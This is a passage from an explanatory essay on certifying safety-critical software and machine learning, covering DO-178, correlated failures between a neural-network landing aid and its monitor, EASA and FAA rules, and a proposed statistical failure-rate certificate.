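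Under DO-178, developers write down what the software must do, then link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. They must also show that the tests exercised the code. The more severe a failure would be, the more of these checks the standard requires, and the more of them must be done by someone other than the author. Littlewood and Strigini write that the authorities demand a very low failure rate, cannot confirm it, and so certify the software by a different and "insufficient" method.

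Independent back-up systems reduce how much depends on any one program. British guidance for nuclear power stations from the early 1990s, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not let operators assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A test of about 30,000 demands without a failure can support that figure. A station that needs to be safer than that has to add separate protection.

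Authorities also limit how equipment may be used, for example by approving an automatic landing system only for certain runways and weather. After approval, airlines and manufacturers must report serious defects and incidents, and the authorities can order a repair or ground every aircraft of the affected type.

This approach has an excellent but imperfect record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, but its source for this dates from 2011. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its specification, so arguably it did not "fail", but checking code against a specification cannot reveal that the specification is dangerous. Reporting did not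 prevent the second crash either. Most authorities grounded the aircraft only after that crash, more than four months after the first.

### A landing aid and its monitor

The safety a back-up system adds depends on how independent it is of the main system. A hypothetical landing aid, for instance, uses a camera and a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, to find the runway and guide the aircraft towards it. A second program, the monitor, checks the network's estimate of the aircraft's position and signals the crew to abandon the landing if the estimate looks wrong. In tests, each program fails in one landing in 1,000.

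It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both fail together in one landing in a million. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the network has failed)

The last term equals the monitor's ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the monitor uses the same camera, and low sun dazzles it in 1% of landings. Each program independently fails in 10% of those landings and never in the others. Each program's overall failure rate is still one in 1,000 (1% × 10%). But both fail in one in 10,000 landings (1% × 10% × 10%), which is 100 times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall rates. If they always failed on the same landings, the joint rate would be one in 1,000 and the monitor would add no protection.

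Testing each program separately would not reveal how often the programs fail together. Directly supporting a joint failure rate of one in a million landings would take about 3 million landings without a joint failure.

Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

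Assuming that versions fail independently can greatly change the estimated chance of system failure. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that vote on each output once a second, where each version is wrong once in a million times. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Even a long test may not reveal that the assumption is wrong. If versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, even if that rate were 1,000 times what independence implied.

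A better monitor for the landing aid would use radio signals and a radar altimeter, which low sun does not affect. It should also be simple enough for engineers to check by the ordinary software standard. The aid and the monitor might still use the same runway database, so one wrong entry could cause errors in both. The monitor must also rarely give false alarms, since each one makes the crew abandon a safe landing. The authority could instead forbid the use of the aid in low sun. In this example, that would prevent every failure, and pilots would land without the aid one time in 100.

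Pilots are a good back-up for the camera in clear weather, but low sun and fog impair their vision as well as the camera's. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals in Utah had a similar weakness, because they saw the same incomplete information as the AI.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes safety nets as a way to certify neural networks. The maker of any such net has to show that the net works in the situations where the network fails, and an average failure rate cannot show that.

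### European and American rules for machine learning

Neural networks do not fit the usual method of controlled development. An engineer can link a requirement to a line of ordinary code, but no particular part of a trained network corresponds to "recognise a runway in rain". The network's behaviour also depends on its training data, so authorities now want evidence about the data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the role it leaves to people. According to EASA's paper for a conference of aviation authorities (2026), Level 0 AI only processes information that has no link to decisions. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under human supervision, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention.

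In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07, to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. EASA's consultation page says it expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules, reports that they cover only Levels 1 and 2. They exclude:

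- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning while in use
- systems that combine different kinds of AI and have a high impact on safety
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check

An AI system that helps pilots with weather predictions could therefore qualify, while a fully autonomous flight-control system could not. This is stricter than the "no-go areas" that the MHRA's workshop proposed for medicine, where an AI tool could still be used under human oversight. For systems within the proposal's scope, the assurance the maker must provide depends on both the severity and the likelihood of a hazard. 120magl gives the example of an automated taxiing system, which might need rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

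To prepare for more autonomy, EASA released further draft guidance (2026) in June that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning. In some of these operations, the human user might be remote or absent. The draft is open for comment until 12 August and does not approve any product.

EASA's conference paper lists the evidence an authority might ask for. The applicant should define the system's purpose, the limits of its use and the decisions it may influence. The applicant should also explain how it chose and labelled its data, and show that the system performs well on cases outside the training data, including abnormal and extreme ones. It also needs a realistic account of what the human does and a plan to detect incidents and declining performance once the system is in use. The agency warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

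Under EASA's rule for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, a tool needs formal approval if people rely on its output without a full and independent check. If somebody does make that check, the tool may not need approval. By the same rule, a medical note-taker could go without approval only if the doctor's review were such a check, and the MHRA has warned against assuming that it is.

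SAE International and EUROCAE, the industry's American and European standards bodies, formed a joint AI committee in 2019. The committee has drafted a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE at a meeting held by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service, which are harder to certify because the approved product keeps changing.

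The first European approvals may be for modest functions. Dubois expected them to begin with systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, then ones that detect other aircraft (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*). If such a system misses a hazard, the crew still has its usual procedures and instruments. That protection would weaken if pilots came to depend on the warnings.

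Rules for language models are further behind. According to 120magl, the 2025 proposal focuses on other kinds of machine learning and leaves generative AI for later. EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference in September 2026.

### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want other AI regulators to adopt numerical limits like those in aviation. Perl also co-wrote the earlier *Beyond Benchmarks*, which argued that regulators cannot certify AI by testing without a causal theory of how it works. In their April 2026 paper, Levy and Perl instead examine how much a statistical test could guarantee within fixed limits.

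In the first stage of its procedure, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the system must cope with. In the second, the developer tests the system. For automatic emergency brakes in a car, the test would work like this:

1. Take a random sample of photographs in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
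3. For each copy, record how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation. Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. Average the estimates over all the photographs and add a margin of error. The system passes if the result is within the authority's limit.

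The tester needs only the system's outputs, so an outside body could repeat the test after every update. The authority can also divide the permitted risk among conditions. If the limit is one failure per billion hours and glare is present 1% of the time, a rate of one failure per 50 million hours of glare would use up a fifth of the limit.

The assumption of a bell curve is the weakest part of the method when the limit is very low. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 1,000 altered copies will usually lie only a little over three away. The tester can confirm the shape of the curve where there are data, but has to assume that it continues the same way much further out. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation.

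Levy and Perl cite evidence that the estimates are accurate. In one comparison, the method estimated a language model's robustness at 94.44%, when the exact figure was 94.61%. That is close enough for many purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

The margin of error causes another difficulty. They calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions but requires very large samples:

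n = ln(1/α) / (2m²)

Here m is the margin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, 23,000 photographs are enough. For a margin of one in a billion, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10^18, which would take 73 years to test at a billion photographs a second. A simple pass-or-fail test would need far fewer, about 4.6 billion photographs without an error. The authority also sets its limit per hour, while the test counts photographs, so someone has to convert one into the other.

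The sample contains only pedestrians the system detected in the original photograph, so any it missed there don't affect the score. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range. Levy and Perl describe their braking example as a proof of concept and give no measured results for it.

The method is harder still to apply to open-ended language. Levy and Perl acknowledge that when testers introduce spelling mistakes into a question, a language model's scores often do not follow a bell curve, so the method cannot give a formal guarantee. They suggest replacing words with others of similar meaning, which usually restores the curve. Even then, a chatbot can phrase a correct or dangerous answer in countless ways, whereas the braking system has a short list of possible answers. There is also no fixed set of questions from which to draw a random sample. Rewording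 a question about the maximum dose of paracetamol tests the chatbot only on close variants of that question, not on how it handles a penicillin allergy.

This objection applies less to a narrower product. If a tool answers only questions about adult doses, and each answer is a number that testers can check against a reference book, then last year's questions from one hospital are a population they can sample.

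Levy and Perl also overstate what aviation has achieved. They treat DO-178 as proof that engineers can verify numerical safety limits for complex systems, although the standard was written on the understanding that nobody could verify such a limit for software. The first stage of their proposal is more useful than the second. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker chooses the threshold its system must meet. Having an authority set the limit publicly in advance would be an improvement, whatever test followed.

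### Is any failure rate acceptable?

Some people think that setting a permitted rate of fatal errors is wrong in itself and that the only acceptable number is zero. They have reasonable arguments. The people who would die did not agree to the risk. A permitted rate can become an excuse to stop improving. If a maker claims a rate that no test can confirm, the public also has to take the maker's word for it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend scepticism about replacing part of an already very safe system with complex software.

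Taken literally, though, zero tolerance would ban every aircraft, medicine and surgeon. Even the limits for airliners permit some catastrophes. Refusing a tool can also lead to more deaths if current practice is more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Because human surgeons make a fair number of mistakes, even a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk, and it might perform operations that no human surgeon could.

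Suppose that in every 10,000 operations of some kind, surgeons make 20 fatal errors and a robot would make 8. Refusing the robot would then lead to 12 more deaths per 10,000 operations. A hospital could also feasibly show that the robot's rate is below the surgeons' one in 500. It would need about 1,500 operations without a fatal error, or about 2,400 with one fatal error. The comparison is harder for an airliner's automatic controls, because flying is already so safe that a new system could be far more reliable than the robot and still make flying less safe.

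The comparison can mislead if it uses the wrong alternative. If the robot gets the easier operations, it will look safer than it is. A hospital chatbot should have to do better than whatever the nurse would otherwise use. Even if fewer patients die overall, the robot's errors may kill some whom a surgeon would have saved. EASA says that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

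Zero tolerance makes more sense for faults that people know about and can prevent. Investigators examine a fatal airline crash even if the accident rate is within every limit, and the authorities can then order changes to the whole fleet. A maker can also rule out some errors by design. A few lines of ordinary code could stop the hospital chatbot from displaying any dose above a fixed maximum, and engineers can check a rule that short completely. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions, although Levy and Perl report that such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. These guarantees cover only the rule as written, so a maximum dose set for adults would not protect a child.
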